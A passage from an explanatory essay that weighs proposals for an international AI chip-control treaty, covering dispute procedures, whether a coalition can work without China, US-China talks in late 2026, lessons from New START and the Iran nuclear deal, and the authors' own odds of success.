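The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to include and thought they had struck the right balance. They invited the critic to propose something better. They also argued that published research and mutual vulnerability would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute.

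The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing. They would be accepting a definite danger, that a rival could cripple their economy, to avoid one that still seems vague. China might want to trigger the destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, or it might fear that an unstable American president would trigger it. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the signs of an AI emergency would come from experts, who are known for disagreeing.

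Another critic argued that whoever decides whether a missing batch of chips is an accounting error or the start of a secret project may have reasons to prefer one answer. In the hypothetical failures in Plan A's own appendix, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies and leaders explain away the warnings. The threat of retaliation can deter deliberate cheating, but officials can still interpret unclear evidence in the way that suits them.

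The MIRI agreement has more procedure. Its technical body could change training limits immediately for 30 days unless the council objects, and a credible concern could lead to a challenge inspection within 24 hours. But the United States and China would each have a veto on the council, so neither would have to accept a ruling against itself.

Kokotajlo offers a partial answer to these obstacles by comparing Plan A to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, much as Allied staffs planned the war together while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. This contact might settle many misunderstandings before they reached a president. But the wartime allies had an obvious common enemy, and governments would need experts to identify the danger from AI.

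The critics seem right about disputes over missing chips, where the parties could agree on rules in advance. For example, a gap of more than 1,000 chips could trigger an inspection, and a country that refused it could lose all deliveries of new chips. Such rules would be much harder to write for research, because nobody knows which discoveries will turn out to be dangerous. The nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)" in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay on the lessons of nuclear verification for AI.

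### Can a coalition succeed without every country?

A treaty doesn't need every country's signature, according to MIRI. If its members control chip factories, the machines inside them and access to cloud computing, countries outside it can't get enough chips to train leading models. Members would offer newcomers supervised computing power and technical help. They would restrict trade with countries that stayed out and ban those countries' AI services. The draft treaty also forbids people and firms from member states to help with banned research anywhere, so that researchers can't evade the ban by moving abroad.

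This is persuasive for most small countries. They can't build the supply chain themselves, and MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

The chips they already have are a bigger problem. MIRI expects these to wear out, but that would take years because most of them are new. Suppose that deliveries stop, that every chip fails at exactly five years, and that a country's purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year. After three years, the country would still have 85% of its computing power. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, its remaining chips could do almost three times as much as all its chips could at the start. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they could do 23 times as much. A coalition would therefore have to persuade or force countries with large stocks to join early, rather than wait for their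 chips to fail.

The treaty has to include China. United States Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200 chips while it tried to build its own chip supply, and that it was probably "many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Being behind makes China's industry look weak, but its move toward its own supply also means that the threat of cutting off American chips is becoming less effective. Kyle Chan told a House committee that China is pursuing every layer of AI, from chips to applications (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). American controls are also pushing China to get more out of each chip (DigiChina, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026).

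Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Nvidia supplied half of the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents added worldwide in the past year, 4% of its share would be 600,000, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in ten days. China alone could therefore break a halt, even though it would stay far behind in an open race. MIRI accepts that both the United States and China would be key members of a treaty.

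The coalition governments are building leaves China out. In November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed, although MIRI considers both crucial. A Chinese spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groups.

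MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue forbidden technology. North Korea is a poor example because it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and MIRI itself says that a single project outside the coalition could be enough for catastrophe.

### What governments were discussing in late 2026

The United States and China have increased their formal contacts on AI, but these don't cover chips. In September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). War on the Rocks classes both measures as confidence-building, not arms control, because neither comes with verification or enforcement. The incident channel was still not operating by mid-November.

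When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement didn't appear in any written statement. It concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could comply with it fully while hiding a million chips.

President Trump has shown little interest in going further. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Xi has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control, but that isn't an offer to admit inspectors.

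Britain has the most ambitious official proposal. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and beneficial use. The checks could eventually lead to inspections, but the announcement doesn't mention counting chips or visiting data centres. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts the plan with a post by Trump, who wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

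No government seems to have publicly offered to let a rival inspect its AI data centres, but researchers have gone further than officials. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the two countries could verify shared safety commitments. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts and wants technical work to start even if a political opening seems unlikely. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends narrower official talks, in which the two countries would exchange some technical practices but would not negotiate over export controls. Such talks may be easier to sustain, but they would postpone the hardest parts of custody while both countries' chip stocks keep growing.

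### How long an agreement might last

Recent nuclear agreements give little reason to expect a chip treaty to last for decades. New START allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, and the two sides carried out more than 300 in total. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year. The treaty lapsed without a replacement on 5 February 2026, after 15 years in force, with inspections only in the first nine.

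The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a procedure for settling disputes, of the kind that Plan A lacks. If Iran and the IAEA disagreed over access to a suspicious site, a commission could settle the matter by majority vote, and the whole process would take at most 24 days. Any major party could also restore United Nations sanctions without facing a veto. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits, but the United States left in May 2018 because Trump thought the deal was too weak. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

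Both arrangements ended for political reasons, even though the inspections had worked. If a chip treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years. At 10% a year, that would fall to 35%. A government that expects a collapse has another reason to keep a reserve.

MIRI's draft would require a state that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and would still let other members act against it afterwards if it raced towards superintelligence. But a government that leaves in order to race has no reason to cooperate, and the other members would have to be willing to use force against a nuclear power.

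### What the authors' own odds are worth

Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

The estimate is a judgement, since there is no record of similar treaties to calculate it from. "Something like it" could also include deals with much less custody than Plan A requires. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare's introduction to a podcast with him. A sceptic could reasonably choose 1%, given what governments were discussing in late 2026. But advocates have an incentive to make their plan sound achievable, so it is notable that these advocates think it will probably not happen.

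The range is still precise enough for some decisions. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars. If governments spent $5 billion on equipment that was useful only under a deal, that would work out to $25 billion per deal at a 20% chance of a deal, $100 billion at 5%, and $500 billion at 1%. Even $500 billion is a third of what the world's AI chips would cost at 2025 prices.
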